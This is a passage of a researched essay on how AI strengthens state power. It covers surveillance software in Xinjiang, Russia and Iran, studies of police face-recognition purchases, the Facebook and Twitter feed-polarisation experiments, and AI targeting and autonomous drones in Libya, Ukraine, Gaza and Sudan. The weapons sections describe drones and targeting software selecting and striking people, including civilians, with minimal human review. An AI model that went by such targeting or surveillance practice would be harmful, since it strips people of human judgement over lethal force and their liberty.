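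China's embassy in London responded to the leaked bulletins in a statement that ICIJ published. It said Xinjiang had suffered thousands of terrorist incidents between the 1990s and 2016 but none in the following three years. It described the camps as vocational training centres whose trainees had full personal freedom and could go home regularly. The government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". The experts ICIJ consulted considered them authentic. One of the documents, a manual for running the camps, requires staff to double-lock the dormitory doors to prevent escapes.

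Even if the attacks stopped, that would not show that IJOP had identified the attackers. A government that locks up perhaps a million people out of 13 million will probably detain some dangerous people whichever list it uses. Human Rights Watch found that many, if not most, of the behaviours IJOP monitored had no clear connection to terrorism. It adds that reliable accounts of violence in Xinjiang are very hard to get because the government controls the information.

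### Unrest, weather and police contracts

The government did so many things at once in Xinjiang that nobody could isolate the effect of the software there. Beraja and colleagues looked for it nationwide by comparing prefectures, the level of government below the province. They counted 9,267 events of political unrest between 2014 and 2020 in a global database of news reports. They also identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms and searched almost 3 million government contracts for any these firms had won, though most of the firms had won none. They then separated purchases by the police and other security bodies from those by hospitals, schools and public banks.

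The study first tested whether unrest led the police to buy more face-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread in the data), police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

This comparison could mislead, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software. The economists therefore used the weather to isolate unrest that was unrelated to such local conditions. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather, but it gives a police force no direct reason to buy software. They used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest. Weather predicted little by itself, but it became useful when combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in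 China on the same day, presumably because rain can only disrupt a protest if people have planned one. Unrest that the weather helped to bring about was also followed by more police purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

Finding out whether the software worked was harder. The police buy it where people are restless, so a simple comparison might make it look as if face recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that favours unrest produced less of it in places where the police already had more of the software. In simplified form, their model is:

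unrest = β₁ × software + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × software) + controls

Here "software" is the stock that the police had bought by the previous quarter and "weather" is the unrest predicted from the weather, both in standard deviations from the average. The controls account for lasting differences between prefectures and for events that affected the whole country. In the basic version, β₂ is 0.92 and β₃ is −0.23. One standard deviation more of weather favourable to unrest therefore raises unrest by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of software, and by 0.69, a quarter less, in one with a stock one standard deviation larger.

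The estimated reduction is a quarter of the effect of weather on unrest, which is a smaller claim than a quarter of all unrest. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half, and in two of the four versions of the model the result is significant only at the lenient 10% level. Where police had bought both software and cameras, the estimated cut was more than half, while cameras without the software had no reliable effect. This would make sense if, without the software, someone had to watch all the footage.

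The placebo test checks whether the result arises because prefectures that buy AI are richer or better run. If so, AI bought for hospitals and schools should also appear to calm unrest. The estimate for these purchases was −0.04, about a fifth as large as the estimate for police purchases and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Beraja and colleagues also found no sign that a history of unrest or the ambition of local leaders explained the pattern. Controlling for past police hiring barely changed the result.

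These checks make the finding fairly credible, but the software was not assigned at random, and the weather is the only part of the design that resembles an experiment. A police chief who buys the software after a protest may also recruit informants or threaten the organisers. The placebo test cannot rule this out, because hospitals don't take such measures. The unrest data come from news reports, so a prefecture that got better at keeping protests out of the news would look calmer than it was. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

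That similarity is also slightly awkward for them because only about a quarter of the events are protests, and it is easier to see how a camera would deter someone from joining a crowd than from making a demand. People who feel watched may become more cautious about everything, or some of the effect may come from other things the police were doing.

Beraja told MIT News, in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that the results suggest the technology "is effective in chilling unrest". But in a footnote to the paper, he and his colleagues write that they do not take their findings to mean that China's political stability comes primarily from AI, though they add "(yet)".

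### Fewer recruits and more software

The study also found that a year after a police department bought face-recognition AI, it was hiring significantly fewer officers and assigning more of its new hires to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is better evidence than anything from Xinjiang that software reduces the need for people to keep watch. But slower hiring does not necessarily mean a smaller force, and an officer at a desk may know more than a patrolman about whom the state is after. The average prefecture in the data hired only about 59 officers a year, so even a steep fall would remove only a few dozen people who might have refused an order.

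The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced 48.6% more software than would otherwise have been expected, or about ten extra products, around half of them for commercial customers. Firms that won contracts from other public bodies in prefectures with similar unrest gained less, which suggests that police work itself contributed to the gain. Beraja and colleagues think this is partly because firms can use what they learn from police footage to build products for shops and offices.

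The economists describe the result as a loop, in which unrest leads the police to buy software, the purchases improve the software, and better software helps to keep the regime in power. They inferred from the timing of a purchase whether the police made it for political reasons. The number of products is also a weak measure of their quality, although the result held when the economists counted only new products and major upgrades.

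### Exports and imitation

The same police contracts roughly tripled the likelihood that a firm would start exporting, compared with contracts from other public bodies. Exporting was still rare. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals among all 7,837 firms, using press reports and the bibliography of a 2019 study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. That bibliography includes a 2015 "safe city" project in Laos by the Chinese company Huawei.

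Companies from other countries also sold surveillance technology. The German company Bosch supplied security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and the American company Thermo Fisher Scientific sold DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police. Beraja and colleagues worry that Chinese exports could create more autocracies, but they say there is only anecdotal evidence that such systems have reached other autocracies. A buyer gets only the software, not the photographs, records and police that made it so oppressive in Xinjiang.

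In April 2023 Iran's police announced that they would use cameras in public places to identify women who broke the compulsory hijab law, and would warn them by text message. Detecting an uncovered head is easy, but to identify the woman, the police must search photographs of the whole female population. If they searched 40 million photographs with software that made one false match in ten million comparisons, each search would produce about four false matches. They would then need a register of phone owners to send the message. Women in cars are much easier to trace, because a number plate identifies the car's owner.

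Russia had less need to import surveillance technology, since its own firms are among the world's leading makers of face-recognition software. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems from different countries, including IJOP and Sfera, which uses face recognition in the Moscow metro. The authorities introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares and linked it to other records, including passport databases. By 2022, police had used it to identify and detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Many people who had protested before also reported that police arrested them ahead of large public holidays, when no protest had begun.

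Moscow's approach needs far fewer people than Xinjiang's because the police already have a list of known protesters and do not have to send officials into every home or guess who might become a threat. The camera only has to recognise someone on the list at a ticket barrier, where the light is good and people face forwards. The 141 detentions are very few for a city of about 13 million, but they give anyone who has been to a demonstration a reason to hesitate before taking the metro.

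Russian law does little to prevent this. A 2022 law restricts how organisations may handle biometric data such as face images, but it exempts the police and the security services. Sania and colleagues list both Sfera and IJOP as still expanding, though they gathered most of their evidence in July and August 2025. They looked only for features that help authoritarian practices and left features that might restrain those practices for later work. They found some of the same features, including many linked databases and weak oversight, in police systems in the United States and Britain.

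## The first tests of whether feeds divide societies, 2018–2023

By 2018 many people blamed social media for political division, usually for one of two reasons. According to the filter-bubble hypothesis, ranking software learns what a user agrees with and shows more of it, so the user rarely meets the other side's arguments and drifts towards more extreme views. The other explanation was that ranking by engagement can favour outrage, including attacks on opponents, which shows users the other side's worst members instead of hiding that side from them. The two explanations therefore call for different remedies.

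The evidence that feeds divide societies was mostly correlational. *Dealing with digital misinformation* (2019) used the likes, comments and shares of Italian and American Facebook users to argue that they had sorted themselves into echo chambers, groups whose members mostly hear from people who agree with them. Surveys also linked polarised attitudes with reading like-minded news, but Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) point out in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that people with extreme views are more likely to seek out such news. Most experiments were brief and used simulated posts. There was also some early evidence against the hypothesis. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite Facebook data in which users' own choices reduced their contact with opposing views more than the ranking did.

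### What Facebook's staff found

Facebook could run much better tests than outsiders could, and the documents that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 describe many of them. Ravi Iyer, who worked on dozens of these internal studies, and the psychologist Juliana Schroeder write in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the 2020 Election* (2023) that removing some of the rewards for engagement reduced reports of bullying and views of misinformation and violent images. Facebook gave reshares less weight in its ranking, and eventually did the same for comments and stopped using predictions of either to rank political posts.

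Those tests measured what people saw. When staff asked users more general questions, about their well-being and how meaningful they found their experience, even large changes to the ranking did not change the answers. The staff concluded that they probably "can't rely on summative sentiment surveys" and proposed asking people about specific bad experiences instead. They may have been right that the questions were too general to detect an effect, but the changes may also not have mattered much to users.

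Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* accuses Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Facebook, of answering the company's critics by refuting an extreme claim that no serious critic had made. It also argues that none of the later academic research is substantial enough to outweigh the company's own evidence. This is fair about exposure, but none of the internal studies that Iyer and Schroeder describe showed that ranking made citizens more hostile to each other over several years. That claim matters most for whether citizens could still act together.

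### Paying people to leave Facebook

In the autumn of 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook for about a month leading up to the US midterm elections. Those who stopped scored 0.16 standard deviations lower than the control group on an index of political polarisation, with a margin of error of 0.08. Other researchers often cited this as evidence that Facebook polarises its users.

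The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) examined the index's components and found the result less convincing. The index combined seven measures, and by far the largest effect was on a question about how often people had recently seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook would be expected to change the answer, and most researchers would not call this polarisation. Without that question, the effect on the index halves and is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimates for the two measures of affective polarisation were −0.08 and 0, neither of them significant.

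The experiment also could not isolate the effect of ranking, because people who leave Facebook lose their friends' posts, their groups and the advertisements as well. Allcott and others repeated the experiment before the 2020 election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom stayed off the platforms for six weeks (Prithvi Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023). They again found no significant effect on affective polarisation.

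### The politicians Twitter amplified

Twitter had an unusually good way to study its own ranking. When it introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed with the newest first. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group of nearly two million daily active accounts with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They examined tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020, and calculated:

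amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was not significant.

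Yet individual politicians' amplification was not significantly associated with their party. Parties' amplification can differ even when their individual politicians' amplification does not, because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose every politician reaches 100 people on the chronological feed and 200 on the ranked one, an amplification of 100%. If one party's two politicians always reach different people, their joint audience doubles from 200 to 400, so the party's amplification is also 100%. If another party's two politicians reach the same 100 people on the chronological feed, and ranking adds 100 different people for each, their joint audience triples from 100 to 300, an amplification of 200%.

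The results gave little evidence that ranking favours extremists. Far-left and far-right parties in Spain, Germany and France generally gained less than moderate ones. American news outlets with a strong partisan slant did gain more than neutral ones, though how much more depended on whose ratings of slant the researchers used. Ranking also did not consistently help the governing party, since the British Conservatives were in government and the Canadian Conservatives in opposition.

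Huszár and colleagues could not say why the right did better. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) later analysed real users' feeds from before Twitter became X. It suggests that right-leaning accounts may have gained from posting more agitating material or from the attention of Twitter's owner, rather than from their politics as such. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found something closer to a filter bubble. For 51 far-left participants, ranking raised the visibility of far-left friends' tweets by about 22%, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 43%.

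The Twitter comparison has a flaw common to most experiments on social networks. Users with the chronological feed still saw tweets that people with the ranked feed had found and passed on, so the study probably underestimates the effect of ranking. It also measured only how many people saw a tweet, not whether they believed it or changed their vote.

### Three altered feeds in 2020

The largest tests of how feeds affect attitudes came from a partnership between 17 academics and Meta, Facebook's parent company. The academics took no pay from Meta, their lead authors had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

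From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election, the researchers changed the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers and compared these volunteers with a control group who kept the usual feed. Each Facebook experiment had about 23,000 participants. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced ranking with chronological order in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports an experiment that removed all reshared posts from the feed. Nyhan and colleagues moved every post from a like-minded friend, page or group down the feed, political or not.

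The feeds changed a great deal, as the figures below show. The figures come from Nyhan and colleagues, Prithvi Iyer, and *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. "Cross-cutting" sources are those that lean towards the political side opposite the user's.

| Feed | Like-minded sources | Cross-cutting sources | Other changes |
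|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | Untrustworthy content up by more than two-thirds, uncivil content down by almost half |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | Political news down by more than half, untrustworthy content down by 31% |
| Fewer like-minded posts | 36.2% | 27.9% | Uncivil content down from 3.15% to 2.81% |

Replacing the usual ranked feed with a chronological one slightly reduced the share of cross-cutting posts, which is evidence against the simple filter-bubble hypothesis that ranking hides the other side. People saw about 2.6 like-minded posts for every cross-cutting one on both feeds, so most of the imbalance seems to come from whom they befriend and follow. The imbalance was also milder than many critics had feared. Only about a fifth of all American users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources,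 and political posts made up just 7% of the typical user's feed.

Ranking nearly doubled the share of uncivil posts compared with chronological order, though they were still only about 3% of what people saw. But ranking also filtered out a good deal of untrustworthy material. Iyer and Schroeder argue that a chronological feed is a poor baseline because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

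Researchers disagree about whether Facebook's ranking separates the audiences for political news. Another team in the project tracked links to political news across 208 million American users. Liberal and conservative audiences were more separate for the stories they saw than for those they could have seen, and more separate still for those they clicked or shared. The team attributed part of this to the ranking. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, replied that ranking had not increased the separation overall.

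Although all three experiments changed what people saw, their effects on affective polarisation were smaller than 0.03 standard deviations and not statistically significant. By Cunningham's figures, the gap on the feeling thermometer in the United States grew from about 25 degrees in 1978 to 50 in 2020, an increase of 1.08 standard deviations based on the spread of answers in 1978. On that scale, 0.03 standard deviations is about 0.7 of a degree, or perhaps somewhat more if answers are now more spread out.

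Other outcomes bear more directly on whether citizens could still resist a ruler together. Removing reshares had no detectable effect on people's confidence in political institutions, their belief that the election was legitimate or their support for political violence. It slightly reduced participants' knowledge of the news, by 0.07 standard deviations, because reshares had included reliable reports as well as dubious ones.

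### Why the results changed the debate

The researchers had registered their predictions in advance and had expected a chronological feed or fewer like-minded posts to reduce polarisation, which made it hard to accuse them of looking for reasons to clear Facebook. They had also used real feeds and enough people to detect small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could have detected a change in affective polarisation of about 0.02 standard deviations. None of their 272 estimates for particular groups of users, such as the most partisan or those who saw the most politics, was statistically significant.

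Researchers concluded that what people see on social media may reflect their identity more than it shapes their views. Axios put this more strongly in its headline, *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* (2023). Andrew Guess was more careful, telling Princeton SPIA (2023) that the researchers had found "limited evidence" of effects on political attitudes and behaviour away from the platforms.

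Later papers from the same project support the original results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation or turnout. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), a cut of about 70% in exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation also produced no measurable change in attitudes. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, call the 2020 null results robust, though their own experiment, run without the platforms' help, found a small reduction in polarisation.

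### What three months could not show

An experiment that changes only some people's feeds cannot detect an effect that reaches everyone. Suppose ranking leads politicians and publishers to write angrier posts, which raises everybody's hostility by c, and using a ranked feed raises the user's own hostility by a further d. Hostility rises by c + d in the control group, which keeps the ranked feed. It still rises by c among people whose feeds are altered, because they read the same politicians and talk to the same neighbours. The difference between the groups is d, however large c is.

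The Polish party said it had turned to negative posts in response to Facebook's formula. If it was right about its own motives, c is greater than zero. Iyer and Schroeder think these incentives for politicians and publishers may be the largest effect of social media. No trial has randomly assigned entire countries to different feeds for ten years, and *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that depend on each individual separately but are a poor way to establish what polarises a whole society.

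Cunningham tried to estimate how much of social media's effect the experiments might miss. The experiments reduced each participant's exposure to political content on Facebook by roughly 15%, for about six weeks before the average survey answer, and did not change what the participant's friends and family saw. Facebook had also reduced partisan content before the experiments began. Given this, he guessed that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the experiments would measure. A measured effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6, or between about a quarter and just over half of the growth in American polarisation since 1978. He also wrote that the results were compatible with social media causing all of that growth, but this requires values near the top of both his range of multipliers and the experiments' margins of error.

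Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media is the main cause. American polarisation had been growing for about 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan news, and polarisation did not rise consistently in other countries that adopted the same platforms. These are good reasons to reject the idea that feeds created the division, but weaker evidence about whether feeds have made it worse since 2012. Cunningham presents his estimate as a rough sketch.

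The circumstances of the experiments also limit how widely their results apply. The participants had already used Facebook, many of them for years, and it may be easier to polarise people than to depolarise them in a few months. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues tested only a reduction in like-minded posts, so they could not tell whether an increase would do harm. The experiments also took place during a bitter presidential campaign, when it is hard to change anyone's mind about politics. Americans get their news from many places, unlike most Facebook users in Myanmar in 2017.

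The feeds have also changed. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, so the 2020 experiment there was already out of date when it was published. According to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), reactions to news organisations' posts on Facebook fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to other pages rose.

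### The emergency measures

Facebook's feed also changed during the experiments. Around the 2020 election, the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that these measures had altered the usual feed, which Guess and colleagues compared with the chronological one. Using a different Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November.

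Guess and colleagues reported 41% less untrustworthy content on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. If the 24% fall applied only to the ranked feed, and only to the last 51 of the study's 91 days, the ranked feed would still have had about 32% less without the emergency measures (1 − 0.24 × 51 ÷ 91 = 0.87, and 0.59 ÷ 0.87 = 0.68). This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the election may have changed what people posted.

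The implications for polarisation are less clear. If the emergency measures made the usual feed calmer, replacing it would have done less to reduce polarisation than replacing a feed without those measures. But Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, and suggested only that some of the study's other results might also have been different without the measures.

*Science* published the criticism as a letter in September 2024, with an online reply from the original team. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they had not reported the 63 changes. The journal's editors, Thorp and Vinson, added an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (2024). Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the editors wanted to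 make the caveat more prominent. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told Thorp that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

The exact dates and effects of most of the measures are still not public. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could change its feed to look better while researchers are studying it, but they do not claim Meta did this. The fall in untrustworthy news lasted until about March 2021. Some employees said Facebook had withdrawn the measures because it wanted to grow.

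## Autonomous weapons and AI targeting in war, 2020–2026

Feeds may affect whether people resist a ruler together, but the ruler still needs somebody to use force against those who do. Between 2020 and 2026, armed forces handed some of this work to software. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the wars in Libya, Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. The Turkish broadcaster A News points out that even in these wars, public information does not always show how much humans were involved in a particular attack.

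### Five steps of an attack

To attack a target, an army has to find it, identify it, decide whether to strike, carry out the strike and assess the result. A remote-controlled drone lets a person do all of this from a distance. An AI targeting system does much of the finding and identifying, while an autonomous weapon does everything up to and including the strike.

| Step | Remote-controlled drone | AI targeting system | Autonomous weapon |
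|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Operator searches through the drone's camera | Software searches records or images | Software searches the area where people sent the weapon |
| Identify | Operator judges what the object is | Software labels a person or building as a likely target | Software compares what the sensors detect with a type of target |
| Decide | Operator | A person approves or rejects the proposal | Nobody, once a person has activated the weapon |
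| Strike | Operator steers the drone | A separate crew attacks | Weapon steers itself |
| Assess | Operator, often with a second drone | Analysts | People, if they have another camera nearby |

The decision to attack matters most for the concentration of power, because that is when a person can refuse. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon still makes a choice, but earlier and with less information. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained why in a 2021 statement, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The weapon attacks when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target, so its user does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack.

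A landmine fits this description without any AI. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* explains that a drone that uses AI only to navigate is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides what it attacks.

### Libya, 2020

The first widely reported claim that an autonomous weapon had hunted people came from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of an arms embargo. In the spring of 2020 the UN-backed government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" attacked his supply convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. According to the panel, these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

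The "or" means that piloted drones may have carried out all the attacks. The panel did not say whether any Kargu-2 was flying without a link when it attacked, or whether it killed anyone. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, raised the doubt about deaths within three months. Some press coverage also misread the text. An article in The Verge, which Rešlová reprints, took the phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces, but the panel was describing losses among their Russian-made air-defence systems.

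It remains unclear whether the Kargu-2 struck autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, had advertised that onboard machine learning allowed the drone to respond to targets such as vehicles and people. After the UN report appeared, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the UN panel had heavily implied autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the drone could be used that way but nobody knew whether it had been, and that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle. Kallenborn acknowledged that a Kargu-2 looks the same from the outside whether or not it is operating autonomously.

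Even if the Kargu-2 attack were confirmed, it would not have been the first by an autonomous weapon. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dives onto any enemy radar it detects. The UN panel listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached the Tripoli government's side in April 2020. The Harpy is unlikely to mistake a civilian for a target because few civilians have powerful radars. The Kargu-2 worried people because it uses a camera, and software that recognises people in images can easily confuse a civilian with a soldier.

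The panel called Turkey's advanced technology "a decisive element" in Haftar's defeat in western Libya. This technology included frigates, air defences, jamming equipment and piloted Bayraktar drones, so his defeat is very little evidence of the effect of autonomy.

### The last stretch in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming gave both armies a strong reason to move some of the operator's work onto the drone, because an operator who loses the radio link loses the camera picture and can no longer steer. Under what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, the operator finds a target and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks it from one camera image to the next and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the link. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone that hit what was probably a Russian tank in this way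 in November 2025, after a person had made the decision to strike.

The available figures on hit rates come from sellers of the technology. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law makes a guidance module that costs from $150 and adds 10% to 20% to the price of a drone. The company claims that the module raises hit rates by two to five times, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. That wide range suggests that the results depend heavily on the pilot, the target and the jamming.

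Suppose a $1,000 drone without the module hits its target 15% of the time. An army would need about 667 drones for 100 hits, at about $6,700 a hit. If a $150 module doubled the hit rate, the army would need 333 drones, at about $3,800 a hit. If the module multiplied the rate by five, the army would need 133 drones, at about $1,500 a hit. Even a doubling, the company's lower figure, would halve the number of flights pilots must make for the same damage. Software can therefore reduce the number of people needed for an attack even when a person still picks every target.

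Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Hindustan Times gives no starting figure, and Salon reports that drones with such functions are still a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used. In the ministry's tests, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry says a human decides whether to use the technology. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as still critical when forces decide to attack.

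### When software picks the target

Some drones in Ukraine have probably killed people autonomously. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, has since said that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. His statement makes the report more credible, though he may also want to advertise his country's technology.

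The main evidence on the Russian side comes from wreckage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* dates the first combat use of the V2U drone to February 2025. Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer inside it, and versions recovered late that year no longer had external equipment for communicating with an operator. If operators could not contact the drone after launch, they could not approve its target. However, wreckage is more reliable evidence of a drone's capabilities than of what it did on a particular flight.

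The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators sent about six small Molniya drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence from a New York Times investigation of the attack. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none transmitted radio signals. Ukrainian specialists said the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted. They found terrain images for navigation and code that specified the kinds of object the drone should attack, probably including propane tanks. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, each with an Nvidia computer. But the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed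 the three civilians, and the specialists who examined it belong to one side in the war.

Researchers also disagree about how autonomous the drone was. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Salon considers the drone less autonomous than the V2U because people had selected the petrol station. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to track particular objects, according to Interia's *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie?*. These descriptions are compatible. The drone fits the ICRC's definition because no person chose which object it hit, but the possible targets were limited to little more than one petrol station.

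The drone hit the building on its way to the target, so the software did not choose the three people who died, either. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building, although piloted drones crash too.

Some drones can reportedly also coordinate with each other. Firstpost cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that flew towards a Russian position at night and coordinated the timing of their attack autonomously. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, but nobody has independently verified this capability. If either kind of system works reliably, one operator could do what now takes several, whether a person or software chooses the target.

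### Lavender and The Gospel

The best-known AI targeting systems are Lavender and The Gospel, which Israel has used in Gaza. +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that Lavender marks individuals as suspected militants, that The Gospel proposes buildings as targets, and that both rank targets for people to approve.

Sania and colleagues, drawing on this reporting, put Lavender's error rate at 10% and say it flagged as suspicious some behaviour common among civilians in wartime, such as changing phones or addresses every few months. Analysts were supposed to check each target, but the reports say they spent about 20 seconds on each person, only to confirm that he was male, because they were under pressure to meet performance standards.

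The Israeli army denies much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also says analysts verify whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own directives. A database that cross-references intelligence can still help produce a list of people to attack, so the two accounts of the software may be closer than they sound. They differ more on how carefully analysts checked the results. Sania and colleagues found little public information about how the army tested or oversaw the system, so outsiders cannot settle that disagreement.

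The system marked up to 37,000 people, according to the press reports. If that figure is right, and the error rate means that a tenth of them were not militants, the system wrongly marked 3,700 people. Checking all 37,000 for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one analyst. The 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and an attack on one person can kill others who were not on it.

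At this speed the analyst can hardly exercise any judgement. Confirming that a target is male catches women marked by mistake, but not men whom the software has confused with militants or whose only suspicious act was to move house after a bombing. To find those errors, the analyst would need to look at the evidence and perhaps ask for more. Spending twenty minutes on each person would take about 12,300 hours of staff time, 60 times as long. Much of the labour the system saves would therefore come from skipping these checks.

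An analyst who approved every name without looking would still be right nine times out of ten, so he would easily come to trust the software and find it hard to justify delaying a strike. He would also rarely learn about his mistakes, since someone else carries out the attack. He could still reject a name, but he would first need a reason to suspect it, and he is unlikely to find one in 20 seconds.

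This would not necessarily be worse than what happened before, since analysts without software also make mistakes and work under pressure. A fair comparison would need their error rate too. But a slower process limits how many mistakes an army can make in a month. Sania and colleagues mention unconfirmed claims that the army has stopped using Lavender, partly because of international pressure. If those claims are true, people outside the army could still influence how it uses such systems.

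### Piloted drones in Sudan

Sudan's war is a useful comparison because drones have transformed it without much sign of autonomy. The army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), have fought each other since April 2023. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, including combatants, according to *Drones are Making Sudan’s War Even Deadlier for Civilians* (Khaled, 2026). Deaths rose 600% from the year before and drone attacks rose 81%, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people. *Drone Strikes Killed More Than 1,630 Civilians in Sudan* (Bernacchi, 2026) reports the UN Human Rights Office's count for the first ten months of 2026.

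KATC's *Sudan's drone war* describes how the RSF used drones in its siege of El Fasher. Nathaniel Raymond, whose Yale laboratory studies the war using satellite images, said that large Chinese-made drones circled above the city, collecting communications data to locate people and blocking their calls for help. Smaller quadcopters then attacked shelters, mosques and community kitchens. One strike on a mosque killed 78 people.

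The Emergency Lawyers, a Sudanese rights group, said some drones in Sudan's war carried visual equipment capable of distinguishing targets, and took this as a reason to suspect that attacks on civilian vehicles were deliberate. The equipment doesn't establish that the drones were autonomous, since a good camera also lets a human operator see the target.

### Soldiers who might refuse

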